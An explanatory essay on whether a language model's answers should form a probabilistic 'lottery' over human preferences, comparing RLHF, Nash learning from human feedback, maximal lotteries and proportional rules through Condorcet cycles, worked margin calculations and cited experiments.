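# Should an AI model's answers be a lottery over what people prefer?

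## What does it mean to treat a model's answers as a lottery?

Given a prompt, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software around it draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the response is complete. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses $y$ for each prompt $x$. Researchers write this distribution as $\pi(y \mid x)$ and call the model, seen in this way, a *policy*. A deterministic policy always gives the same response to a prompt, while a mixed policy gives two or more with positive probability, so two people who type the same question may get different answers.

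These probabilities are usually a by-product of the text on which engineers trained the model and of later adjustments to improve its answers. Some work in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, instead treats them as the outcome of something like an election. People disagree about which answer is best, a voting rule combines their preferences, and under some patterns of disagreement the rule returns a lottery over several answers.

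### From comparisons to a policy

Developers cannot write down everything that makes an answer good, but people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer. So annotators read a prompt with two responses and pick one. With many annotators, the share who pick response $y$ over response $y'$ for prompt $x$ estimates the *pairwise preference probability* $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. A value of 0.5 means people are evenly split, and 1 means everyone prefers $y$.

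The standard way to use such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) outlines the method, developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers, then fit a reward model to the comparisons, and finally adjust the policy so that its responses earn a high reward. The reward model gives each response a single number $r(x,y)$. The usual link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies Elo ratings in chess:

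$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

People split evenly between two responses with equal rewards, and about 88 percent choose a response that leads by 2 points. The final step normally includes a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's distribution moves away from that of the reference model, the model this training starts from.

Giving each response a single number, its reward, puts all responses in one order. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited data and no constraint on the scores, the reward ranks responses by their average chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. In social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' preferences, this is called the Borda rule, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda.

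Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed to do without the reward. Their method, NLHF, trains a preference model that takes both responses as input and returns the probability that a person prefers the first. These probabilities need not fit any single ranking. The target of training is the policy that does best against its most dangerous rival:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

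In the formula, $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a random person prefers a response drawn from $\pi$ to one drawn from a rival policy $\pi'$. The minimum is $\pi$'s score against its strongest rival. The maximum is the highest such score any policy can achieve, and "arg" means that the solution is the policy that achieves it rather than the score. No policy can guarantee more than one half, because the rival may be an exact copy of it. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that some policy, possibly a mixed one, guarantees exactly one half.

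The same formula describes a game in which two players each submit a policy, and each player's score is the probability that their policy's response is preferred to the other's. If both submit $\pi^{*}$, neither can gain by switching alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, so the solution is called the *Nash policy*.

### Three people and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the solution has to mix answers. The prompt asks for a favourite colour. Ana ranks red first, then blue, then green. Bob ranks green, red, blue. Carla ranks blue, green, red. Their votes on each pair of colours are as follows.

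| Pair | Ana | Bob | Carla | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red or blue | red | red | blue | red, 2 to 1 |
| Blue or green | blue | green | blue | blue, 2 to 1 |
| Green or red | red | green | green | green, 2 to 1 |

Each person ranks the colours consistently, but the majority preferences form a cycle: red beats blue, blue beats green, and green beats red. This is called a *Condorcet cycle*, after the Marquis de Condorcet. There is no *Condorcet winner*, meaning a response that a majority prefers to each other response in a head-to-head comparison. Whichever colour the model gives, two of the three people would prefer the same other colour. The Borda rule does not pick a winner either, because every colour beats one rival with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3, so all three averages are equal.

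We can find the answer that NLHF gives by using margins. The *margin* of one response over another is the share of people who prefer it minus the share who prefer the other. Red's margin over blue is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and blue's margin over red is −1/3. A *maximal lottery* is a distribution over responses whose expected margin is zero or more against every other distribution. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, write this condition as $p^{\top}M \ge 0$, where $p$ lists the lottery's probabilities and the matrix $M$ holds the margins. They count voters instead of using shares, which changes only the scale. Testing the lottery against each single response is enough, because its expected margin against any distribution is a weighted average of its expected margins against single responses.

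Suppose the model gives red, blue and green with probabilities $r$, $b$ and $g$. Against a rival that always gives red, it gains 1/3 when it draws green and loses 1/3 when it draws blue, so its expected margin is $(g-b)/3$. Its expected margin is $(r-g)/3$ against a rival that always gives blue, and $(b-r)/3$ against one that always gives green. In a maximal lottery none of these margins can be negative, and they add up to zero, so each must be zero. The only maximal lottery is therefore $r = b = g = 1/3$. Brandl and Brandt note that the maximal lottery is always unique when the number of voters is odd.

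Any other choice loses to some rival. A model that always gives red loses by two to one to a model that always gives green. A model that tosses a coin between red and blue does better, but a model that always gives red still beats it with probability 7/12, counting red against red as an even split.

A margin of $m$ is equivalent to a winning chance of $(1+m)/2$, so the maximal lottery also solves the maximin formula above. Halpern and colleagues state that the Nash policy is exactly the maximal lottery when the prompt is fixed, the list of responses is finite and there is no KL penalty. Germain Kreweras introduced maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed them in 1984. A maximal lottery is also called a *von Neumann winner*, the term *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) uses for a randomized policy that beats or ties every other policy. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal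 lottery gives that response every time, however slim its majorities.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also trained models on the puzzle. They generated 2,048 artificial comparisons from a population whose preferences formed a cycle over three colours, and used them to tune copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The copy tuned with a Nash-type method gave each colour about 33 percent of the time. The copy tuned with RLHF always gave green, although nothing in the preferences favours green. The researchers attribute this to chance events in training that leave one colour with a slightly higher reward, after which optimization puts all the probability on that colour. The experiment used one prompt, three one-word answers and invented voters, so it shows that training can reach the mixture but not how often real preferences form cycles.

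### The model as a voting rule

Maura-Rivero and colleagues conclude from this that a language model is a *probabilistic social choice function*, a rule that turns voters' preferences into probabilities for the candidates. For a given prompt, the candidates are all responses up to some maximum length, the voters are the people behind the comparison data, and training turns their preferences into probabilities. On this account, developers should align a model by choosing a rule with good properties and then pushing the model's distribution as close as possible to the one that the rule prescribes.

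*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a little more carefully between the function, which maps any population's rankings to a policy, and the policy, which is the output for one population. On either definition, RLHF also involves such a function, which puts all the probability on the Borda winner when there is no KL penalty. Developers who tune a model on comparisons are therefore applying some voting rule, whether or not they think of it that way. Maximal lotteries always select a Condorcet winner where one exists. They also have a property that several theorists regard as the mark of Borda's rule: if two separate groups of voters would each choose a certain lottery, the two groups together would choose it too. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) therefore presents them as one way to settle the long-standing disagreement between Borda and Condorcet.

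So far the thesis is a description that is hard to dispute. It becomes contested when it treats the probabilities as a collective decision with some authority, so that a model that answers red 60 percent of the time has got the group's decision wrong. Munos and colleagues come close to this view when they argue that, with three groups of nearly equal size, a near-even spread over three responses fits the diversity of human preferences better than a single response does.

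Actual training makes the step harder to justify. The KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model, whose habits nobody voted on, so the final probabilities reflect earlier training as well as votes. Maura-Rivero and colleagues raise this complaint against RLHF, but it also applies to NLHF with a KL penalty. In addition, the voters are annotators, and most users never voted.

The preferences used in training sometimes come from another model instead of people. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) tested Direct Nash Optimization, a method from the same family as NLHF, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model. Three rounds of training raised its win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o from 31.7 to 45.3 percent, but GPT-4o both rated the training responses and judged the test. A judge that scores each response separately produces a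 ranking, and a ranking contains no cycles. Tsai and colleagues add that the practical algorithm only approximates the theoretical one and does not inherit its guarantees. Nash-type training can evidently improve a model's scores without making its probabilities reflect any public disagreement.

### Uncertainty and variety

Models also vary their answers for reasons that have nothing to do with voting. Sometimes the model lacks the knowledge. Asked for the year of an obscure battle, it may spread its probability over several years, of which only one is right. Sometimes many answers are equally good. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, give the example of a request to name an animal that lives in the desert, which any desert animal satisfies. (Ambiguous questions produce a spread too, and there the sensible course is to ask the user what they meant.)

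These cases look much alike from the outside. Goloburda and colleagues tested 16 methods for estimating a model's confidence, on five models, and every method did worse on questions with several correct answers than on those with one. The method that did best on single-answer questions scored 0.64 on them but 0.39 on questions with several correct answers, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

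A better way to tell the cases apart is to ask what would determine the right probabilities. In the battle example, the true year should have probability 1, so more knowledge would remove the spread across years. In the desert animal example, the exact probabilities hardly matter, and giving camel 20 percent is no more correct than giving it 40. In the colour example, people's preferences set the probabilities at one third each, and complete knowledge of those preferences would not remove the mixture.

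*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) argues that whether variation in a model's answers is welcome depends on their purpose. Variation is a fault in answers to factual questions but useful in brainstorming, and when a model portrays social groups or their values, it helps avoid erasing some of them. The lottery thesis is closest to this concern about representation, but it requires more than a range of answers because it prescribes a probability for each one.

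### What is in dispute

Current models rarely behave like a lottery over opinions. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that even on dilemmas where people split about evenly, repeated samples from one model usually agree with each other more than 90 percent of the time. The study notes that one fixed stance nudges millions of users in the same direction, but it does not recommend that an assistant sample its advice from the population. The basic disagreement is whether a cycle in people's preferences is a reason to mix answers at all, or only a tie that developers may break as they like. If the model does mix, it is unclear whom the lottery treats fairly, because each person may have a fair chance before the draw, but a user sees only one answer after it. Many users also expect the same question to get the same answer. The mixture may also change in use,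 because sampling settings such as temperature, which makes likely tokens more or less dominant, can alter the probabilities that training produced.

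## When does Nash training call for mixed answers, and in what proportions?

In the colour puzzle every answer loses to some other answer, so the Nash policy has to mix. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved the general result in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, assuming that no two responses tie and that training has no KL penalty. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Nash policy always gives it. Otherwise, the policy mixes at least three responses.

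When a Condorcet winner exists, a policy that sometimes gives any other response loses to one that always gives the winner. When none exists, a policy that always gives the same response loses to whichever response beats it. A policy that mixes only two responses, A and B, also loses. If A beats B, a rival that always gives A ties when the policy draws A and wins when it draws B.

A cycle is therefore necessary for mixing, but not sufficient. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses. Three of them form a cycle, with majorities of 51, 51 and 54 percent, but the fourth beats each of the three, with majorities of 53, 52 and 51 percent, so the Nash policy always gives the fourth response.

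More generally, the responses fall into tiers. Each tier is either a single response or a group that forms a cycle, and every response in a higher tier beats every response in a lower one. The Nash policy draws only from the top tier. If that tier has three responses, all three get positive probability, but in a larger tier some may get none. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, four responses form a cycle. The Nash policy picks three of them with probability one third each and never picks the fourth, although two thirds of people prefer the fourth to one of those three.

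### How often is there no winner?

With only a few responses, there is usually a winner, even among people whose opinions have nothing in common. If three people each pick one of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, 12 of the 216 equally likely combinations (5.6 percent) produce a cycle. Liu and colleagues varied the share of a population that holds each of the six rankings and found a cycle in about 6 percent of cases.

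Winners become rare as the list of responses grows. For $k \ge 3$ annotators and $n$ responses, Liu and colleagues proved that

$$\Pr(\text{a Condorcet winner exists}) \sim n^{\,1-k/\lceil k/2\rceil}$$

where $\lceil k/2\rceil$ is half of $k$ rounded up, and the sign $\sim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. With three annotators the exponent is −1/2, so a list a hundred times as long makes a winner about ten times less likely. With five annotators it is −2/3, and for larger odd numbers it approaches −1.

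The proof assumes that each annotator strictly ranks all the responses and that the rankings are drawn independently from a *Luce model*. This model gives every response a positive weight. The annotator's first choice is drawn at random with probability proportional to weight, the second is drawn the same way from the remaining responses, and so on. If all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely, which is the classical assumption in this literature. Liu and colleagues allow unequal weights, as long as the ratio of the largest to the smallest stays bounded as the list grows. The chance that a winner exists still shrinks toward zero if some of the annotators, fewer than about half, rank the responses in any way.

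The bound on the weights matters for language models. Most strings a model could produce are gibberish, which everyone ranks below a sensible answer, so adding a million more would not displace a winner. The $n$ in the formula is better read as the number of serious contenders, which may be small for many prompts.

The result also assumes that the number of annotators stays fixed as the number of responses grows. In a Luce model, a person prefers a response with weight $\lambda_i$ to one with weight $\lambda_j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$. This is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry formula, and Liu and colleagues prove that preferences of that form always have a Condorcet winner when there are no ties. So if one response has the highest weight, it will be the winner in a sufficiently large population. The theorem's cases without a winner arise in small panels, whose few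 members happen to disagree cyclically. A developer who asks three people about each prompt could therefore train a lottery that a panel of three thousand would not support.

There is little evidence from real judgments. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes a maximal lottery over whole models instead of single responses. It uses votes from LMArena, a website where users type a prompt, read two models' responses side by side and vote for the better one. The data are 37,109 votes on 23 models from April to July 2025, in the four most common prompt languages. The lottery gave all its weight to one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so there was no cycle at the top.

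That single winner concealed much disagreement. Khalaf and colleagues looked for pairs of models on which speakers of different languages had opposite majorities. For the five most divisive pairs, two randomly chosen language groups disagreed 42 to 47 percent of the time. Some of these comparisons rest on very few votes. On English prompts, the majority for Anthropic's Opus 4 over Gemini 2.0 Flash came from 54 votes, while the opposite majority on Chinese prompts came from 5. When the researchers instead chose the lottery that did best for its worst-served language group, it gave weight to four models.

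We can't use LMArena's data to measure how often preferences over answers to one prompt form a cycle. Each voter writes their own prompt and compares two responses to it, so the totals average over thousands of different questions. A model can beat all others on average even if many individual prompts have no winning answer, and the reverse is also possible. To find a cycle for a single prompt, several people would have to compare every pair among at least three responses to it. Khalaf and colleagues write that preferences about language models are often intransitive, meaning that they fit no single ranking. But the Nash policy calls for mixed answers only if the intransitivity occurs among the best responses.

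### The rule for three options

When three responses do form a cycle at the top, a simple rule gives their probabilities. Suppose R beats B, B beats G and G beats R. Write $M_{RB}$, $M_{BG}$ and $M_{GR}$ for the three winning margins, and let the policy give the responses with probabilities $r$, $b$ and $g$. Its expected margins against the three simplest rivals are:

- against a rival that always gives R: $\;g\,M_{GR} - b\,M_{RB}$
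- against a rival that always gives B: $\;r\,M_{RB} - g\,M_{BG}$
- against a rival that always gives G: $\;b\,M_{BG} - r\,M_{GR}$

None of these can be negative in a maximal lottery. If we multiply them by $r$, $b$ and $g$ and add them up, the total is the policy's expected margin against a copy of itself, which is zero. All three probabilities are positive, so each expected margin must be exactly zero. Solving the equations gives

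$$r : b : g \;=\; M_{BG} : M_{GR} : M_{RB}$$

Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the *other two*.

Suppose R beats B by 55 to 45, B beats G by 60 to 40, and G beats R by 65 to 35. The margins are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. The Nash policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, which is 0.20 for R, 0.30 for B and 0.10 for G. Dividing each by their total, 0.60, gives probabilities of 1/3 for R, 1/2 for B and 1/6 for G.

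B gets half of the probability even though a majority prefers R to it, so these proportions do not measure popularity. G beats R by the largest margin, and only B beats G, so a policy must often give B to avoid losing to a rival that always gives G. The probabilities depend on the ratio of the margins, not their size. If the majorities were 50.5, 51 and 51.5 percent, the margins would be ten times smaller, but the probabilities would be the same.

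In an example from Munos and colleagues, the probabilities do seem to follow the sizes of groups. There are three responses and three types of people. Type 1 always prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, type 2 always prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$, and type 3 always prefers $y_3$ to $y_2$. Each type is evenly split on every other pair. Type 1 is slightly rarer, with a share of $1/3-\varepsilon$, while types 2 and 3 each have a share of $1/3+\varepsilon/2$.

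Only one type has a firm view on each pair, so the margin on that pair equals that type's share of the population. If $\varepsilon = 1/30$, the types make up 30, 35 and 35 percent. Then $y_2$ beats $y_1$ by a margin of 0.30, $y_1$ beats $y_3$ by 0.35, and $y_3$ beats $y_2$ by 0.35. By the three-option rule, the Nash policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ with probability 0.35 each and $y_3$ with probability 0.30. RLHF always gives $y_1$, because its average margin against the other two answers is slightly higher than the average margin for $y_2$ or $y_3$.

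Munos and colleagues value the Nash policy's near-even spread, but its small imbalance disadvantages the wrong group. Type 1 is the rare type and favours $y_2$, yet the response that loses probability is $y_3$, which is favoured by type 3, a type as common as type 2. The probabilities match the list of group sizes only because the margins do, and the rule sets each response's probability according to the margin between the other two.

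They also argue that the Nash policy is less sensitive to small changes in the population. As $\varepsilon$ passes through zero, RLHF switches from always giving $y_1$ to always giving $y_2$, while the Nash probabilities hardly change. This holds as long as the preferences still form a cycle. Khalaf and colleagues invented an example of what can happen when they no longer do. English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3 and model 1 to model 3, each by a margin of 0.6. Spanish speakers agree about the first two pairs but prefer model 3 to model 1 by the same margin.

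If slightly more than half of the pooled population speaks Spanish, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, which creates a cycle. The three-option rule then gives models 1 and 3 nearly one half each. If slightly more than half speaks English, model 1 beats both others and gets all the probability. A small change in the share of Spanish speakers can therefore move model 3 from nearly one half to zero.

### When more support lowers a response's chances

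More strangely, the rule can make an answer less likely when it gains supporters. In the example with R, B and G, suppose that 5 percent of the population switches from ranking R just below B to ranking it just above, and nothing else changes. R now beats B by 60 to 40 instead of 55 to 45, which doubles the margin between them to 0.20. The probabilities become 2/7 for R, 3/7 for B and 2/7 for G, so R's probability drops from 33 to 29 percent.

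G's probability rises from 17 to 29 percent. B beats G, which limits how often G is used, but when R becomes stronger against B, B is used less and G more. This violates what social choice theorists call *monotonicity*, which requires that a response's probability not fall when people move it up in their rankings and change nothing else. Kim and colleagues list maximal lotteries among the rules that lack this property, while the Borda rule has it. Within a three-way cycle, a response can gain probability by losing less heavily to the response that beats it, but never by beating the other one more heavily.

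An annotator could exploit this to make the model say R more often by voting for B over R, as long as the cycle holds. Kim and colleagues construct a case where dishonest voting has larger effects. Three groups make up 5/12, 1/4 and 1/3 of the population. Each group ranks its own response first and is evenly split over the other two. If everyone votes honestly, response 1 beats both of the others, so the Nash policy always gives it.

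If everyone in the third group pretends to prefer response 2 to response 1, the votes form a cycle: response 2 beats response 1, response 1 still beats response 3, and response 3 still beats response 2. In this cycle, response 3's probability is proportional to the margin between responses 1 and 2. The false votes make that margin wide, which raises response 3's probability from zero to one half. If the three groups are closer to equal in size, the same false votes make response 3 almost certain, although only a third of the population puts it first. Real annotators would need to know a lot about everyone else's votes to do this on purpose.

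### A close split is not a cycle

Nash training does not mix answers when a disagreement has only two sides, as many public disagreements do. If 51 percent of people prefer answer A and 49 percent prefer answer B, A is the Condorcet winner and the Nash policy gives A every time. If two people in a hundred switch from A to B, it gives B every time. Kim and colleagues' main objection to both RLHF and NLHF is that they give all the probability to the leading answer, however small its lead.

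Maura-Rivero and colleagues' experiments with Gemma 2 2B illustrate both halves of the theorem. Self-Play Preference Optimization, the Nash-type method that split its answers evenly in the colour puzzle, rewards a response for beating other responses from the same model. The researchers also ran it on a population without a cycle at the top, in which three people in five ranked blue first, then red, then green, and the other two ranked red first, then green, then blue. It gave blue almost every time, although 40 percent of the population ranked blue last.

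RLHF gave red almost every time because red had the best average result. When the researchers removed green from the options, RLHF switched to blue. The self-play model, which was trained with a Nash-type method, gave blue with or without green. The Nash-type method is more consistent and follows the majority, but it does nothing for the 40 percent in the minority.

Liu and colleagues describe NLHF's mixed answers as a way to preserve minority preferences. Their own theorem implies that this holds only when there is no winner, and even then the three-option rule does not guarantee a minority a share proportional to its size.

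In practice a model trained with NLHF may still divide its answers on a 51 to 49 question, because actual training includes a KL penalty. The size of this effect is easy to work out. Let $t$ be the strength of the penalty and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. With the same penalty on both players, the best reply to an opponent gives each response in proportion to its probability under the reference model times $e^{s/t}$, where $s$ is the response's chance of beating the opponent's draw. At the equilibrium the opponent plays the same policy $\pi$, so

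$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\;e^{\,(s_A-s_B)/t}$$

If the opponent draws A, answer A scores 0.50 and answer B scores 0.49. If the opponent draws B, the scores are 0.51 and 0.50. Either way, A scores 0.01 more than B. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the odds of A are therefore $e^{0.01/t}$.

| Penalty strength $t$ | A, reference model even | A, reference model gives A 20 percent |
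|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 21.6% |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 40.5% |
| 0.001 | more than 99.9% | 99.98% |

The people are the same in every row and both columns. How often the model gives A depends on a setting that engineers choose for other reasons, such as keeping the text fluent, yet a developer could report the 52.5 percent figure as a fair reflection of a divided public. If the reference model leans towards B, the trained model can give the majority's answer less than half the time.

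The penalty can make the model's answers match the public's preferences quite closely, as it does with an even reference model and $t = 0.25$. In that setting, a 51 to 49 split produces A 51 percent of the time, and a 60 to 40 split produces it 60 percent of the time. The match is poor at 90 to 10, where the model gives A 83 percent of the time. This agreement is unlikely in an actual training run, where the reference model is rarely even and the penalty is usually much weaker.

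As the penalty weakens and $t$ approaches zero, mixing that comes from a close split disappears, as the table shows, but mixing that comes from a cycle remains. In the colour puzzle with an even reference model, each colour has a probability of one third at every value of $t$.

### Lotteries that follow the shares of opinion

People who hear that a model should "reflect the diversity of opinion" may expect it to answer a 51 to 49 question with A 51 percent of the time and B 49 percent of the time. Some researchers call this aim distributional pluralism. The rule that achieves it is *random dictatorship*, not a maximal lottery. Random dictatorship picks one person at random, with equal chances for everyone, and gives that person's first choice, so each response's probability equals the share of people who rank it first. The rule is monotonic, and no group can raise the probability of its favourite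 by voting dishonestly.

Kim and colleagues turn the idea into a requirement that other rules can partly meet. They divide each response's probability by the share of people who rank it first. A rule satisfies *population-proportional alignment* with strength $\alpha$ if this ratio is never below $\alpha$. Random dictatorship has $\alpha = 1$, or perfect proportionality. A rule that gives zero probability to a response that some people rank first has $\alpha = 0$ and fails the requirement.

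No rule can satisfy this requirement, at any positive strength, and always select the Condorcet winner. If people split 51 to 49 between two answers, the Condorcet winner gets all the probability, so the other answer's ratio is zero. Developers therefore have to choose between following majorities and representing first choices, and NLHF follows majorities.

Random dictatorship also has a practical problem, because preference data consist of pairwise comparisons, which do not reveal first choices. The table below describes two populations I constructed to fit the earlier example. In both, R beats B by 55 to 45, B beats G by 60 to 40, and G beats R by 65 to 35.

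| Ranking, best to worst | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| R, B, G | 35% | 15% |
| R, G, B | 0% | 20% |
| B, G, R | 25% | 45% |
| G, R, B | 20% | 20% |
| G, B, R | 20% | 0% |

In population 1, first choices are 35 percent for R, 25 percent for B and 40 percent for G. In population 2, they are 35, 45 and 20 percent. No amount of comparison data can distinguish the two populations, so no method that uses only such data can carry out random dictatorship. Kim and colleagues prove this with a similar pair of populations. A maximal lottery can also differ greatly from first choices. In population 1, it gives the lowest probability, 1/6, to G, which has the most first choices, and one half to B, which has the fewest.

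A response's share of first choices cannot exceed its worst result in any pair, because anyone who ranks it first also prefers it in every pair. Kim and colleagues divide each response's worst result by the sum of all the worst results to get its probability. In the example, the worst results are 0.35 for R, 0.45 for B and 0.40 for G, which total 1.20.

| Rule | R | B | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash policy | 33% | 50% | 17% |
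| Method of Kim and colleagues | 29% | 37.5% | 33% |
| Random dictatorship, population 1 | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Random dictatorship, population 2 | 35% | 45% | 20% |

Because the sum is 1.20, every response's probability is at least 1/1.20, or 83 percent, of its share of first choices, whichever population is the real one. The method is also monotonic, so if R's lead over B grows to 60 to 40, R's probability rises from 29 to 30 percent. With only two responses, the worst results add up to 1, so a 51 to 49 split gives probabilities of exactly 51 and 49 percent.

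The guarantee weakens as the list of responses gets longer. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on comparisons can guarantee every response more than $2/M$ of its share of first choices in all populations, where $M$ is the number of responses, so with ten responses the limit is one fifth of that share.

Making answers proportional also makes them less popular. Kim and colleagues tested the rules on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred the Nash policy's film to a randomly chosen one 77 percent of the time, but the policy never chose some films that people had ranked first. They preferred the proportional method's film only 60 percent of the time, but every film's chance of being chosen was at least 49 percent of its share of first choices. An adjustable version of the method moves gradually from proportionality towards the Condorcet winner.

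The results for language models are weaker and fall well short of the theory. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on questions about ten colours, using 1,000 simulated evaluators. The worst-served colour received about 9 percent of its proper share, compared with almost nothing under Direct Preference Optimization, a common variant of RLHF that needs no separate reward model. For more general prompts, they simulated a population in which 80 percent wanted one kind of answer and 20 percent another. When the groups differed in the level of expertise they wanted, the proportional method scored 0.143 for proportionality and the standard one 0.132. When they differed in whether they wanted a friendly style, the scores were 0.50 and 0.38. The researchers attribute part of the small difference to errors by GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model that sorted the responses into groups.

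*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2025 paper by Daniel Halpern and three co-authors to which Kim and colleagues relate their method, proposes a weighted ensemble of reward functions instead of a single one. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for any two responses, the total weight of the reward functions that favour one of them equals the share of annotators who prefer it. Such an ensemble can reproduce a cycle even though each member ranks the responses consistently, as Ana, Bob and Carla do in the colour puzzle.

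A developer could turn the ensemble into a lottery by drawing one reward function at random, according to the weights, and giving the response it scores highest. But calibration alone does not determine how often each response is given. If each ranking in the table of populations becomes a reward function with the matching weight, the two populations produce ensembles that are perfectly calibrated to the same comparisons, yet one gives G 40 percent of the time and the other 20 percent.

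If the options are three colours, we can measure each one's share of opinion by asking people to name their favourite. Open-ended answers are harder, because people who agree on substance may still prefer different wordings, in which case almost every first choice is unique. Someone has to decide which responses count as the same answer before a model can match the shares of opinion.

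## Why randomize instead of always giving one answer?

A developer whose preference data contain a cycle could have the model always give one of the responses in the cycle instead of using a lottery. There are several arguments against this, but some of them support a different lottery from the one Nash training is meant to produce.

### Breaking a cycle

Halpern and colleagues argue for maximal lotteries by pointing out that when preferences form a cycle, any deterministic target must break it somewhere. In the colour puzzle, every choice overrules two of the three people.

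The puzzle is too symmetrical to settle from preferences alone. If we replace red with blue, blue with green and green with red in everyone's ranking, Ana gets Carla's old ranking, Carla gets Bob's and Bob gets Ana's, so the same three rankings remain. A rule that ignores the names of people and colours must therefore give each colour with probability one third. To always give one colour, a rule has to use something other than preferences, such as alphabetical order.

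A random draw also brings in something other than people's preferences. If Ana gets blue instead of red, the only explanation is the draw. A published tie-break rule is no more arbitrary, and it lets users know what they will get. An outsider can check the rule by asking the question once, but would need about 950 draws to check that a model gives red a third of the time, within three percentage points.

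One argument for the lottery is that a fixed tie-break favours the same people every time, which may deny others a fair chance. But most cycles are less symmetrical than the one in the puzzle, so a rule can choose one response without using chance or alphabetical order. In the earlier cycle, R beats B by 55 to 45, B beats G by 60 to 40 and G beats R by 65 to 35. If we ignore the narrowest majority, R's win over B, then B still beats G and G still beats R, so B wins. Several established voting rules resolve a three-way cycle this way.

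The Nash policy also gives B most often here, but the two methods can disagree. If B beat G by 65 to 35 and G beat R by 60 to 40, ignoring the narrowest majority would still select B, while the Nash policy would give R half the time. The argument from arbitrariness therefore shows that chance is unavoidable only in an exact tie, which is unlikely in a large set of comparisons.

### Small changes in the population

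Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy is less sensitive than RLHF to small changes in the mix of people providing preferences. This would be useful because a different sample of annotators would produce slightly different majorities, and a model's behaviour should not depend much on which annotators the developer happened to hire.

With two options, however, the Nash policy jumps from one answer to the other when support crosses 50 percent. At an exact tie, every mixture of A and B is a maximal lottery. If one person changes sides, only the lottery that always gives the majority's answer remains maximal. In general, the policy can jump only where more than one lottery is maximal, which also happens at the border between having a winner and having a cycle.

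Even inside a cycle, how smoothly the lottery changes depends on the size of the majorities. In the earlier example, moving 5 percent of the population from B to R raised G's probability from 17 to 29 percent. If the majorities had been 50.5, 51 and 51.5 percent, moving half a percent would have had the same effect. A survey of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so it could not establish the right probabilities for such a cycle. Halpern and colleagues add that a new response can change the lottery no matter how closely it resembles an existing one.

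A KL penalty removes the jumps, because the game then has a single equilibrium that changes continuously with the preferences. The change can still be steep. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and the penalty strength is 0.01, A's probability rises from 27 to 73 percent as its support grows from 49 to 51 percent. The penalty also makes RLHF continuous, so the sharp contrast that Munos and colleagues draw between the two methods holds only when neither uses the penalty.

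Random dictatorship fits the argument better because if 1 percent of people change their first choice, no response's probability changes by more than one percentage point, however many options there are.

### A policy that no rival beats

By definition, no rival is preferred to the Nash policy on average. In rock-paper-scissors, this property protects a player against an opponent who tries to predict their moves. A player who always chooses rock loses once the opponent notices, but choosing each move at random a third of the time leaves no pattern to exploit. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* calls this the "concealment role" of mixing and traces it to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory.

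*Economic Fables* uses the choice of whether to carry an umbrella to distinguish decisions from games. If nature determines the rain, the choice is an ordinary decision. It becomes a game only if a rain god with his own interests controls the weather. Choosing an answer for a user looks much more like an ordinary decision, because the user is not trying to guess the answer in order to defeat it.

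The exact probabilities also don't matter if no opponent reacts to them. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14*, prove that every action a player mixes over in equilibrium is a best response to the other players' strategies. Against a rival who gives each colour a third of the time, a model that always gives red scores one half, the same as a model that mixes. Mixing does better only when the rival can find out the model's policy and adapt to it.

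Some people exploit predictable systems, and randomizing can deter them. Osborne and Rubinstein mention random tax audits as an example. A company could also exploit an assistant's fixed recommendations by studying them and tailoring its products to them. But the probabilities that best deter such a company depend on what it stands to gain, not on how many annotators prefer one response to another.

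Competing developers are more like the rival in the formula. If one assistant always answers red, another that always answers green wins two thirds of the votes when people compare them side by side. That gives the first developer a commercial reason to mix its answers, although mixing only secures a draw. This commercial reason does not explain why a user should welcome a random answer.

### Other meanings of a mixed strategy

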